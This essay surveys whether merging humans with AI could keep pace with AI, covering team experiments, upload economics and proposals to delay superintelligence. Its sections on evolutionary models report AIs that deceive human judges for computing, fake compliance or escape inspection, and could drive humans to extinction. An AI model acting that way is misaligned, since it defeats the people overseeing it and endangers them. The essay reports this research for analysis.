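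Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better partner alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). An average combination would therefore rank at about the 41st percentile of the better partner's results.

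People with AI did usually beat people without it, but Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, warn against confusing this with beating AI alone. A weak chess player who copies an engine's moves plays far better but adds nothing to the engine's play. Only the harder comparison, with AI alone, matters for the merger position, because merged people would have to keep up with AI that has no human attached.

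The result depended most on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination tended to beat both. In one experiment on classifying birds, people got 81% right, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. When the AI did better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone, a pattern Josh Clark (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, sums up as "Poor Performers Make Poor Supervisors". In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

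Some simple arithmetic shows how someone with useful knowledge can still lower the score. Suppose the AI gets a share *a* of the answers right. The person corrects a share *c* of its mistakes, but also overturns a share *w* of its right answers. The team's accuracy is then

*a* × (1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*) × *c*

and the person helps only if (1 − *a*) × *c* is greater than *a* × *w*. The table assumes a person who catches half of the AI's mistakes.

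| AI's accuracy alone | Most that any partner could add | Right answers the person can overturn before doing harm |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 27 points | 18% |
| 90% | 10 points | 5.6% |
| 99% | 1 point | 0.5% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 points | 0.05% |

If an AI is 99% accurate, a person who catches half of its errors still makes the team less accurate than the AI alone if they also overrule more than about one in 200 of its correct answers. Catching half would probably also get harder as the AI improves, since the remaining mistakes are likely to be subtle.

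Teams did better at creating things, such as text or images, than at making decisions. One likely reason is that someone choosing between two answers can only accept or overrule the machine's, while someone writing a report can keep the best paragraph of a bad draft. But far fewer of the experiments tested creating things than making decisions. The experiments also all date from January 2020 to June 2023, before any current model existed. Better AI should make results like the one for fake reviews more common and results like the one for birds less common.

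Research published since then suggests that people can help a stronger machine if they don't make the final decision. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* combined more than 40,000 diagnoses by people and AI models for over 2,100 realistic written cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only people or only models. People and models made different mistakes, which tended to cancel out. The diagnoses were made separately and then pooled, so no doctor could overrule a model that was right.

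Another experiment used no people. In *Modeling the Centaur*, David Shoresh (2024) simulated a team by pairing Maia, a program trained to imitate human chess players, with Leela, a superhuman engine. He found that the pair had high potential to outperform either program alone if something chose the right one in each position. A network that had learned to make this choice without any chess expertise did better than an expert. The result is mixed for supporters of merging, because the humanlike player was worth keeping but a machine was better at deciding when to use its moves.

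Controlled evidence on the newest systems is scarce, even in chess. Among 84 groups of chess studies from 2023 to 2026, Ciancarini and Pareschi found only seven that tested whether people and AI complemented each other, and none involved a language model.

### Two mathematical results from late 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI model, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach until Claude, in his words, "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

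Twelve days later Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, on the invariant subspace problem. Roughly, the problem is whether every well-behaved transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of that space into itself. The answer is no. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras explains in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) that an internal model found the counterexample and Anthropic's researchers then confirmed it.

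The first case resembles what Licklider hoped for, with a person choosing the direction and a machine doing the laborious part, except that the laborious part now included much of the mathematics. In the second, people mainly checked the answer, and even checking may not need them for long. A day after Alpöge released the first proof, the Lean community reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that it was correct. Lean is a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A formal version of the second result also passed proof checkers. People did supply the questions, which mathematicians had been asking for decades.

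The two cases show that in 2026 a model could find the decisive idea for a famous problem, and that a professional mathematician could fall behind a model near the end of a project he was guiding. They cannot show how much Alpöge contributed. Testing whether he was essential or only saved a week would require running the same model without him. Two results in 12 days also do not establish a trend from teams towards machines working alone, especially as one is a proof and the other a counterexample. Both are successes from one company, in a subject where software can confirm an answer. A person may be harder to replace in work where results are harder to check, such as running a hospital.

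### A long partnership or a short one?

*Cyborg periods*, a forum post from the ACS research group, generalizes Licklider's interim. Each field starts in a human period, in which people clearly outperform AI. It may then enter a cyborg period, in which the two have different strengths and teams beat either alone, and finally an AI period, in which the human contribution is "negligible to negative". Fields would pass through these stages at different times. The post says global supply chains have been in a cyborg period for decades, and that some fields may never leave it while others may skip it.

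On this reading, even a brief cyborg period matters a great deal, because people would be more powerful and still making the decisions. They could use that power to make AI safer or to agree on limits. The order in which fields were automated would affect whether they succeeded. If AI research were automated before safety research, for example, the period might end before anyone had used it well.

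The essayist Gwern Branwen is more pessimistic about centaurs. In a comment reproduced in *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018), he says their era lasted "barely a decade" in chess and at most a year in Go. He thinks it should have been obvious that engines would keep improving until the human partner became a liability, and he calls it irresponsible to have offered centaurs as a reason not to worry about jobs. A reader objected that chess and Go are poor guides to the rest of life because their moves are limited and both players see everything. Gwern replied that the people who made centaurs famous had been willing to generalize from chess when it supported their case.

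This is a good answer to those people, but it doesn't answer the objection. A company's problems have no fixed rules, and much of what its managers know is not written down. That is a reason to expect longer partnerships in management than in Go, though mathematics is also far more open than a board game, and AI has advanced quickly there. The two readings differ less than they seem, since both imply that most partnerships will end. They disagree mainly about how long the partnerships will last and how much people can do in the meantime.

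How long people remain useful in a team with AI may depend partly on how much time they have to think. In chess, people seem to have kept a role longest in correspondence chess, where they had days to find what the engine had missed. If the same holds elsewhere, human judgement would lose its value soonest where fast rivals force quick decisions, and people merged with AI would often face such rivals.

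### A closer link

Studies of teams that work through a screen could underestimate a true merger. Many of the failures in freestyle chess came from slow typing, mouse slips and misread evaluations, which a direct link between person and machine might remove. David Bach (2026), in *The Missing Half of the AI Revolution*, calls the present integration "thin" because a chatbot responds to what he types and not to the state he is in. He reports that AI tutors that track a student's attention can more than double the speed of learning. But Bach runs a company that sells this kind of sensing, and faster learning again benefits the person without showing that the pair would beat an AI alone. Still, a machine that could detect how sure someone was might be better at choosing when to defer, which is where the teams in the experiments went wrong.

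Ciancarini and Pareschi distinguish between teams whose members keep their own roles and a tighter "Centaurian" integration, in which the partners depend on each other and increasingly decide as one. Most of the evidence is about the looser teams. In principle, a tightly merged person could understand why the machine recommended a move instead of having to trust it, but nobody has tested how much that would help.

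But a screen also has advantages that a merger would lose. The mixed groups of diagnosticians did well because people and models made different mistakes. If a machine shaped someone's hunches from the inside, the two might start making the same mistakes. Someone at a screen can also consult four engines and compare their answers, as the winners did in 2005. They can switch to a better model the day it comes out, while someone with an implant might need an operation to do so.

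A closer link would not make the brain faster, either. Licklider already thought computers were too fast for one person, and proposed that each machine divide its time among many users. A machine linked to only one brain could avoid being held back by learning when to ignore the neurons, as the network in Shoresh's experiment learned when to ignore the humanlike player. A person linked to such a machine might perform almost as well as an AI with no human part. But as the machine improved, input from the brain would be useful less often.

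## Economic and evolutionary models of competition with AI

A person merged with a machine could keep using their biological brain long after it stopped improving their work, as long as they could afford to. If merged minds have to pay for their computing, those that keep their human traits may lose out to those that drop them. Most writers who have modelled this competition discuss uploads, because a program is easier to copy, edit and price than a person with an implant.

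### Moravec's argument

In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) imagines a future in which computers fill most of the inhabited universe. Uploaded people live in them alongside AIs at least as clever as they are, and everyone sells their work for memory and computing cycles. Those who earn too little shrink and disappear, or merge with other ventures.

An upload would do badly in this market. People deprived of their senses soon start to hallucinate, so Moravec thinks a computer would have to simulate a body and surroundings for the upload. It would also have to present abstract data as familiar objects, such as books or gold coins, which the upload's mind would then have to turn back into abstractions. Moravec compares the upload to someone in a deep-diving suit plodding along among acrobatic dolphins. He estimates that a brain takes up less than 10¹⁵ bits and that the body and surroundings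 take a thousand times as much. An equally intelligent AI with no body might therefore need only a thousandth of the storage. (The real handicap is probably smaller, since uploads living in the same simulated town would not each need their own copy of it.)

The upload can cut its costs by becoming less human. Each step in Moravec's argument depends on an assumption.

| Step | What it assumes |
|---|---|
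| Uploads must earn their computing time | They have no savings, benefactor or legal right to it |
| AIs do the same work with less computing | Hardly any well-paid work needs a human kind of mind |
| Uploads swap the simulated body for a cheap program that feels roughly the same | They stay sane and can accept the loss |
| Still behind, they replace their innermost mental processes with programs bought from AIs | The new parts work with the old ones, and uploads would rather change than shrink |
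| The result "could in no sense be considered any longer human" | Being human depends on how a mind thinks, and not on its descent |

Each purchase in this story makes sense to the upload that makes it, just as each operation made sense to Dave, and nobody attacks the uploads or forces them to change. But Bostrom's comparison of becoming posthuman with growing up fits the story badly. A child who stops playing with toys has usually found something better, while Moravec's upload gives up its body because it can't afford the storage.

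The first assumption is the easiest to challenge, because an upload with a private income could keep its body and ignore the market. The fourth is uncertain because nobody knows whether a mind can exchange parts as a computer can.

### Minds without play or feeling

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two ways competition among uploads could go wrong. In the first, neuroscientists learn to separate mental abilities into modules and connect modules from different minds. An upload then has little reason to be good at arithmetic, or even at managing its own life, because it can hire a module that does the job better. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily and earn more. Over time, uploads that prefer to do their own thinking lose out.

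The remaining economy might be immensely rich and capable but contain no conscious beings. Bostrom has no objection to silicon minds, but he doubts that every efficient arrangement of modules would be conscious. A large company coordinates thousands of people and makes complicated plans, yet few people think the company itself feels anything.

In the second scenario, the workers are conscious but do nothing except work. Humour, love, games and parenting helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but Bostrom sees no guarantee that they will do the same for uploads. The most successful mind might spend all its time improving the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

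Play might survive if it advertised something useful. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is healthy enough to carry it, and a good joke may show that someone is clever. Bostrom gives three reasons for doubt. First, many such displays attract mates, but uploads can reproduce by copying. Second, an auditor could inspect an upload's abilities directly, which could make displays unnecessary. Third, some displays, such as gang violence, add nothing worthwhile to life.

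Bostrom does not predict either scenario. The most efficient mind might be about as large and varied as a human one, because a mathematical module may work well only with the language module it developed alongside. Bostrom claims that we have no strong reason to expect this, and that the progress of recent centuries is poor evidence for it. Incomes have risen because economies have grown faster than populations, since people raise children slowly and often want fewer than they could support. But uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, and their population might double in days.

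### How a small advantage adds up

Bostrom's argument does not require most uploads to want to change. A toy example shows why. Suppose that 99% of uploads are unaltered and 1% have dropped their costly human traits, and that the altered group grows faster by 0.1 a year in continuous terms. After *t* years, the ratio of altered to unaltered uploads is

(1/99) × e^(0.1 × *t*)

The groups are equal when this ratio reaches 1, which takes ln(99)/0.1, or about 46 years. After another 46 years, the shares are reversed, with 99% altered and 1% unaltered. The time is inversely proportional to the difference in growth rates.

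| Difference in growth rate, per year | Years until the shares are equal | Years until they are reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 460 | 919 |
| 0.05 | 92 | 184 |
| 0.1 | 46 | 92 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 18 |
| 2.3 | 2 | 4 |

The last row is less extreme than it looks. If altered uploads doubled every 10 days and unaltered ones every 11, their growth rates would differ by about 2.3 a year.

Persuading more people to stay unaltered would help little. Even if only one upload in a million changed at the start, instead of one in a hundred, changed and unchanged uploads would have equal shares after 138 years, with annual growth rates that differed by 0.1.

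However, the unaltered group could grow even as its share of the population fell. If it grew by 2% a year, it would be more than six times its original size when its share reached 1%. But if computing capacity limited the population to a billion minds, the same fall in share would shrink the group from 990 million to 10 million. Bostrom distinguishes between losing share and shrinking in number, and considers both disastrous, because even if the unaltered group keeps growing, the altered minds take resources that others could have used for better lives. If the only concern is whether humanity survives, losing share is much less bad, provided that the altered majority leaves the others alone.

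The example also assumes that the difference in growth rates never changes. No one has data on how large that difference would be, or even on whether dropping human traits would make an upload grow faster.

### Hanson's copied workers

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, reverses Moravec's assumption. In *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994), he supposes that engineers can copy a brain before they can design an AI of human ability. Uploads would then be the only software able to replace most workers.

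His example is a contract lawyer who uploads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hardware to run her costs $10 an hour, lawyers earn $200 an hour, and she would find life worth living at a wage of $12. A copy of her could borrow the price of its hardware, repay the loan from its wages and still be glad to exist. So could each further copy, until competition pushed the wage down to about $12. A few such lawyers could fill the whole profession with their copies, as long as there were too many of them to collude to keep wages up. Other lawyers could accept the same wage or stop working.

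Hanson developed this idea into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016), in which "em" is short for emulation. In a passage quoted by Econlib, he expects wages to fall to "near the full cost" of the hardware that runs an em. Schons's figures imply that an em would cost $40,000 an hour, more than almost any human worker, so the economy Hanson describes could begin only after computing became far cheaper.

Cheap copying would also change what uploads were like. Lenders would look for capable people willing to work for very little, and those people's values would spread with their copies. Uploads would keep only as much leisure as improved their work enough to justify the time. They would raise few children, because a copy of a trained adult can start work immediately. Many might see deleting a short-lived copy as no worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much.

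Hanson nevertheless thinks that this world would be human, and that people could gain from accepting it. The uploads would be copies of particular people, and in his scenario nobody understands the brain well enough to redesign it, which would prevent Moravec's fourth step. He expects uploads' lives to differ from ours about as much as ours differ from those of farmers and foragers, who were also human. A copy would exist only if the original thought its life would be worth living. If the original preferred many poor copies to one rich one, Hanson sees this as similar to parents choosing the expense of children over a life of leisure.

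Total wealth would grow too. Hanson suggests in his book that the economy might double every few weeks. Ordinary people who owned shares in it could stop working and keep getting richer.

The economist Bryan Caplan objected in Econlib (2016) that employers would choose the most robot-like people to copy. Ems would then differ little from AI, and he thinks it silly to discuss their love lives. His objection also weakens Hanson's argument from consent. If only people who are content to work all day get copied, the world will fill with workers who say their lives are good. They may be right, but we can infer little from their agreement about whether the rest of us would want to live as they do.

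A bigger problem is that AI may come first. Hanson says the upload era might end once human-level AI became cheap enough, and forecasts by neuroscientists and AI researchers now put such AI decades before the first upload. If an AI could do the lawyer's work for $1 an hour, her wage would fall towards $1, and she could not pay for her hardware even if she gave up all leisure. Uploads that had to earn a living would then face the competition Moravec described from the start.

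### Groups of identical copies

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, thinks individual uploads would also lose to groups of copies. He calls such a group a superorganism if its members are willing to die for its shared aims. Suppose an upload works best in the hour after breakfast. The group could save her state at the start of that hour, run a fresh copy for each short task, and delete that copy afterwards. No copy would run long enough to get tired or bored, which Shulman thinks might multiply output several times.

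The group could also teach a thousand copies in different ways, make the next generation from the most successful copy, and delete the others. Uploads who objected to deletion could not compete with groups that did this. Once wages had fallen to the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage would let these groups outbid everyone else for computing power.

Shulman expects some people who share Parfit's view of survival to be willing members. For them, deleting a copy made this morning loses only a morning's memories, since other copies carry on their projects. This is awkward for supporters of uploading, because the view that makes uploading easiest to accept also makes those who hold it easiest to use in this way.

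Superorganisms might also be more dangerous in war. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other with a first strike but certain to lose 90% of its own population in the retaliation. Ordinary people would have a strong reason not to attack, but a superorganism could regard the losses as routine deletions and replace its members after winning.

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* (Overcoming Bias) that property and contracts would achieve most of the same gains. A copy could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Total loyalty also has drawbacks. If a million copies learn a million different jobs, nobody may be able to combine their knowledge into one mind, and a group that keeps returning to a single saved state loses most of it. Hanson adds that people already share values closely in small teams but much less across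 nations.

He gives good reasons to doubt that one superorganism would take over everything. But his alternative is little comfort to someone who uploads to live a very long time, because in both scenarios the typical worker is a copy that accepts an early end.

### When institutions stop needing people

People could lose control of the world even if no one is uploaded and no AI takes over by force. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people have influence partly because they vote and spend, and partly because institutions cannot work without them. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has a practical reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated. That reason weakens if AI supplies most of the revenue and fighting power. Companies and governments that kept people in charge out of principle would risk losing to rivals that did not.

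Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. People are relatively disempowered when their share of influence shrinks, even if they are growing richer, and absolutely disempowered when they can no longer secure even what they need.

Supporters of merging can reply that merged people would keep a human presence inside these institutions. That would help only while the institutions had some use for the biological part of a merged person, and a company that did not need human managers would not need that part of a merged manager.

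*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that technical progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. The criticism is reasonable, since mass unemployment or political revolt might disrupt the building of data centres, but it doesn't show that the disruption would come in time.

Harris (2026), *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models how selection might work on AI itself. In the model, AIs design their successors and humans decide how much computing each design gets. The AIs don't necessarily become more successful over time, because an AI may design worse successors. But if success has an upper limit, and every AI has some minimum chance of founding a line of designs just like itself, the population ends up concentrated on the most successful designs it can reach.

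Uploads could probably meet that second condition easily, because they can copy themselves exactly. So the reliable copying that protects an upload from unwanted changes would also help selection preserve whatever traits sell best. Harris also finds that if deceiving human judges brings an AI extra computing power, selection favours deception along with ability.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, look for conditions under which selection would favour AI that helps people. In their model, helping slows an AI's reproduction, but humans repair helpful AIs first after a breakdown that affects all the AIs of one type. Helping therefore works like insurance. If humans can tell perfectly which AIs have helped, the share of helpful behaviour that selection favours is

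*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*) × *h*

or zero if this is negative. Here *p* is the chance of a breakdown in each AI generation, *c* is the fraction of its offspring that an AI gives up by helping, and *h* is the AI's ability to repair itself as a fraction of what humans can do for it.

With a 2% chance of breakdown and a 10% cost, an AI that cannot repair itself does best by helping 20% of the time. Once its own repair ability reaches about a fifth of what humans offer, it does best by not helping at all. AIs can therefore stop gaining from helping people while people are still much better at repairing them.

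Some help may also be too little to keep humans safe. In one set of simulations, humans were safe once the helpful share exceeded 32%. In 1,000 runs from the same starting point, they reached safety within ten human generations 52% of the time, and the difference between runs was due to chance. Early breakdowns slowed the AIs and gave the human population time to grow. If the AIs could not repair themselves at all, they could never drive humans to extinction, because their own numbers collapsed when too few people were left to repair them.

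Human control might not have a lasting effect. Lo and Zhao calculate that if helping reduces an AI's reproduction by 5% per generation and earns no reward, the ratio of helpful to selfish AIs falls to about 8% of its starting value after 50 generations (0.95⁵⁰). If those 50 generations took 25 years, the difference in growth rates would be about 0.1 a year, as in the toy example. With a new generation every month, the same decline would take about four years.

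Lo and Zhao chose these numbers to illustrate the model, and they modelled AIs and ordinary humans, not merged minds. But merged people who supported their unmerged relatives would also spend resources that their rivals kept. They would need some reward for doing so, or enough wealth that the loss didn't matter to them.

### Living on property

An upload with a private income could refuse every purchase in Moravec's story. Hanson advises people to prepare by owning shares and property, because he expects wages to fall and the value of capital to rise. Schons's figures imply a running cost of about $350 million a year, so an upload earning 5% on its investments would need $7 billion. If computing became a thousand times cheaper, it would need only $7 million. Hanson also expects interest rates to rise in a fast upload economy, which would reduce the amount further.

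Property can protect an upload's way of life without protecting its share of power. Suppose two uploads start with equal wealth and earn 12% a year. One reinvests everything, while the other spends 10% of its wealth each year on its simulated body, friends and music. Their fortunes grow at about 12% and 2%, so the ratio between them grows by about 10% a year. The second upload keeps getting richer, but it owns a shrinking share of the world's wealth.

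Whether humanity could keep its fortune is less certain. Hanson compares the fear that uploads would seize everyone's property to the fear that short people will kill all the tall ones tonight. Short people don't do this, partly because they have tall friends and partly because another group, such as blond people, might be the next victims. He therefore wants uploads to use the same courts and markets as everyone else. Bostrom points out that a powerful group can steal subtly by getting governments to pass laws in its favour. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that owning capital would keep people in control.

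England's landowners offer a partial precedent. Before the Industrial Revolution they owned most of the land and dominated Parliament. Much of the new industrial wealth went to other people, but many landowning families stayed rich for generations. However, the manufacturers who overtook them were humans who needed food from the landowners' estates, and uploads may own nothing that an AI needs.

People without property would have no such protection. Hanson told Gizmodo that other humans might or might not give them charity, and that charity from ems might be a chance to become an em.

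### Taxes and limits on copying

Bostrom prefers taxes to bans. A government could tax uploads that outsource their thinking to modules and subsidise those that keep a whole mind, so that the economy still used modules where they were most valuable. He doubts that people in a free market would pay for enough whole minds. Millions might want humanlike minds to exist in the distant future, but each would know that their own contribution made almost no difference and would spend the money on something else.

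The bioethicist James Hughes wants a guaranteed income for everyone. In a 2006 debate with Hughes, Hanson asked who would count as poor. A copied worker might have far less income than an unemployed human but also need far less to live on, and its million copies might together be rich.

A guaranteed income would also require a limit on copying. If 1,000 uploads had a right to support and doubled in number every week, the government would be supporting more than a billion after 20 weeks. Hanson accepts that strict limits could keep wages high, but says they would prevent most possible uploads from existing. He counts those missing uploads among the poor. Someone who thinks we cannot wrong people by never creating them would find the limits much easier to accept.

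Limits on copying uploads would not keep wages up if companies could still copy AIs. They also would not stop Moravec's process, because a single upload can replace its own parts without making copies.

Enforcement is difficult too. Lo and Zhao give an example in which inspectors misjudge 10% of AIs, and an AI's growth is reduced by 10% if it complies, 15% if it fakes compliance and 20% if it escapes inspection. A penalty that reduces growth by less than about 12% doesn't deter selfish AIs. If the penalty is above about 56%, AIs do better by faking compliance than by complying, because mistaken punishment harms honest AIs too much. A law requiring uploads to keep their human traits could have the same problem with uploads that only pretend to have them.

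Countries might also compete to have the weakest rules. If two economies started at the same size, and the strict country's doubled every four weeks while the lax one's doubled every three, the lax economy would be about 20 times as large after a year. Shulman expects such differences to push countries with rules to abandon them, or leave those countries at the mercy of others that had none.

### One authority over everyone

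Bostrom concludes that if competition leads towards empty or joyless minds, only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could prevent it. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance, a superintelligent machine or a moral code that enforced itself. Unlike a single country, it could subsidise play without falling behind, because it would have no rivals. It could leave most of life alone and intervene only to protect humanlike minds.

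Shulman suggests how rival powers might build one. Each would contribute copies of a thoroughly tested upload to joint inspection teams. The teams would search every territory for violations and then return to their saved states, which would keep them from changing sides or taking military secrets home. With enough hardware, there could be one inspector for every resident. He acknowledges that the same inspectors could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny.

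A singleton would also remove much of the merger position's advantage over the Terrans' ban on artilects. If merged minds can stay human only under an authority that controls how every mind on Earth copies and alters itself, that authority might be able to enforce the ban instead. The ban would be harder to enforce, because one hidden artilect might defeat it, whereas taxes on outsourcing could survive some cheating. But both policies require much the same powers, and for merging to work, the authority would need them before the less human minds grew too strong to control.

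### Being paid to be human

Human traits would survive competition with AI if somebody paid for them. Chess players still earn a living, even though a phone can beat them, because audiences want to watch people play. Moravec allows that a few uploads might find a niche making "human-flavored art". *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that value will move towards things that are hard to measure, including a "status" economy based on human agreement and meaning.

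An AI might imitate a human singer for a fraction of the cost, so the singer would need to prove that a human made the songs, as sellers of valuable paintings prove who painted them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that this kind of verification will be very profitable. The proof would matter only to customers who cared whether the singer was human, and so far all of those customers are humans.

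If AIs never came to care, people and humanlike uploads would mostly be paying one another, like islanders who earn their living by singing to each other but have to import all their food. For uploads, the imports are electricity and computer chips. However good their songs were, the islanders would run out of money unless they also sold something to the mainland or owned property there.

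## Proposals to enhance or upload people before building superintelligence

Competition with AI threatens merged people only once powerful AI exists. The forecasts that place superhuman AI decades before the first upload largely assume that developers will keep building AI as fast as they can. Some writers want to reverse this order by delaying AI, speeding up enhancement or uploading, or both.

### Stopping AI and raising human intelligence

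Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone if anybody builds it soon. Yudkowsky advises humanity to "back off and augment", which means halting AI and then making people smarter.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls for a halt that is global, lasting and enforceable. Governments would monitor and restrict advanced computer chips, limit the publication of methods that make powerful AI cheaper to build, and steer leading researchers towards safer work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty of this kind that would still let people use today's safe AI. MIRI therefore takes a Terran position for now, but it wants the halt to end once people know enough to continue.

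People would need to know how to solve alignment, the problem of giving an AI goals that humans can safely live with. Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem solvable in principle in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But they think today's researchers are not clever enough for their belief in a solution to be good evidence that it works. Asking an AI to solve the problem is risky, because an AI able to do so might already be dangerous. Smarter humans might succeed. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, on the same website, adds that humans come "pre-aligned", with basic motives that other people share and reasoning that others can usually follow.

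tsvibt (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, also expects human intelligence amplification to make extinction less likely, and frankly gives Yudkowsky's opinion as part of the reason. Others doubt that unenhanced humans have had a fair chance. One commenter on MIRI's 2024 strategy update estimates that only 10 to 20 people have ever tried an original approach to alignment. That is a small number from which to conclude that the problem is beyond us.

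Time is the more obvious difficulty. Another commenter on the update says that editing known genetic variants in an embryo could already add about 30 points to the resulting person's IQ, if someone could edit enough of them. Even if that is right, an enhanced child born today would not be doing research for 20 to 25 years, as a reader of *New cause area human intelligence amplification* points out. The proposal's answer is that if dangerous AI is 40 or 50 years away, getting enhanced researchers ten years sooner would still help. That is true, but few people now expect AI to take so long, so the plan depends on the halt.

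Whether enhancement helps also depends on what the enhanced people want. In the comments on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects them to get better at alignment but also at making AI more powerful, which would leave everyone in much the same position. A halt to AI development would reduce this problem only if it also stopped the enhanced people, who would be the cleverest people alive and so the best at evading it.

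*The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (Beren, 2025) argues that aligning radically enhanced humans seems harder than aligning AI. Supporters of repeated embryo selection talk of IQs of 300 or more, and Beren regards such people as practically a successor species. Neuroscientists have nothing like the control over a brain that developers have over an AI, which they can inspect and retrain. The one advantage he sees is that such people would probably not exist until late this century, which leaves more time to prepare.

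Beren's comparison is less convincing for smaller changes. Parents have always raised children without controlling their brains, and a woman with an IQ of 160 is still recognisably human. But nobody knows how intelligent researchers must be to solve alignment. If an IQ of 160 is enough, some people already have it, and if it takes 300, the fact that the researchers started out human is much weaker evidence about what they will want.

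### Buterin's case for merging

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, arrives at the idea of merging humans with AI through a different argument in his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. According to Fortune (2023), he wrote it in reply to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, and shared much of Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but wanted more caution about AI.

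Buterin first considers putting one international body in charge of superintelligent AI. He doubts that people would trust any such body. In nine small polls on Twitter, he asked whether respondents would rather see a single group get advanced AI ten years before everyone else or delay it by a decade for everyone. A majority chose delay every time, and in seven of the polls delay won by at least two to one. (His followers are hardly typical of the public, but he got the same result whichever group he named.)

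The opposite approach is to have many competing AIs, so that none dominates. Buterin has tried to keep power spread out in Ethereum and found that it took constant effort. The share of users running the network's most popular program fell from over 70% to under 45% only because people worked to reduce it. He expects the strongest self-improving AI to pull ahead too quickly for anyone to restore the balance. Even if the balance held, humans might live as the AIs' pets.

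The remaining option is merging humans with AI, which Buterin would approach in stages. Developers would start with tools that keep a person involved throughout, such as a drawing program in which artist and AI take turns improving a picture. Brain-computer interfaces would then cut the delay between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds. Biological enhancement and uploading might follow. Buterin thinks this is the most natural path to a future that is both superintelligent and human. People would give feedback at every step, so they would have less reason to hand over high-level planning to a machine. The approach also gives AI developers something to build, whereas people worried about AI usually tell them to stop.

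He recognises that merging could give powerful people a further advantage and that a device that can write to the brain is dangerous. So he wants an open-source movement focused on security to lead the work, instead of companies with proprietary devices.

Buterin explains why people might want to merge more convincingly than he shows that they could do it in time. He says that unless a world government can stop every small group with a few chips, somebody will eventually build an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than we do. That AI might arrive while everyone else is still at the drawing-program stage, and a faster link would not make people decide any faster. His plan therefore needs some way of slowing independent AI. He suggests one when he asks whether an outright ban on extremely advanced AI research, perhaps with exceptions for medicine, might be more popular than licensing a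 few companies.

### Choosing the first person to upload

A different plan is to upload a small number of trusted people before anyone builds synthetic superintelligence. Engineers could copy the uploads, run them quickly and perhaps make them smarter. The uploads would solve alignment or stop others from building dangerous AI. Most people would not need to merge, but they would have to trust the people uploaded first.

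*Uploading Brain into Computer* (Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy, 2018) compares choosing whom to upload first to deciding what sort of god we would like to have. It advises against a popular election. It recommends volunteers aged 21 to 65 who are competent in research, averse to conflict and motivated more by fairness and kindness than by power. It also suggests a long training period, an idea borrowed from the selection of the first American astronauts, so that the organisers can get to know the candidates and the candidates have time to withdraw. Project staff and their families could not volunteer, because they might feel pressured to.

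These rules test how a candidate behaves among equals, which is sensible for choosing an astronaut. But a woman who has been kind for 40 years may have been kind partly because she had friends she didn't want to offend and laws to obey. Nobody has seen how a person behaves after becoming a thousand fast copies that can rewrite themselves. Errors in the emulation could also make her a different person from the one the project chose.

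A commenter on MIRI's update observes that the owner of a server would have absolute power over any upload running on it. The owner could pause her, edit her or run her until she gave in. The public would then need to trust the owner as much as the upload.

Advice from uploads would also be expensive. Even if an upload ran at five times human speed, a running cost of $40,000 an hour would mean paying $8,000 for each hour's worth of human thought, compared with perhaps $200 for a senior professional. The 20,000 chips that ran one upload could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of an AI model that needed 8 to 16 chips per copy. The plan therefore makes sense only for work that nobody would entrust to an AI and that ordinary people could not do themselves.

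### Two dangerous transitions instead of one

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers three reasons for wanting emulation before synthetic AI: we might understand emulations better, they might inherit human motives, and the change might happen more slowly. He is cautious about the second reason because humans can be selfish and cruel. Even an exceptionally virtuous person might act unpredictably if made superhumanly intelligent and offered the chance to rule the world.

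His larger worry is that humanity would have to survive two transitions, first to emulations and then to synthetic AI, which could eventually become much more capable than any copied brain.

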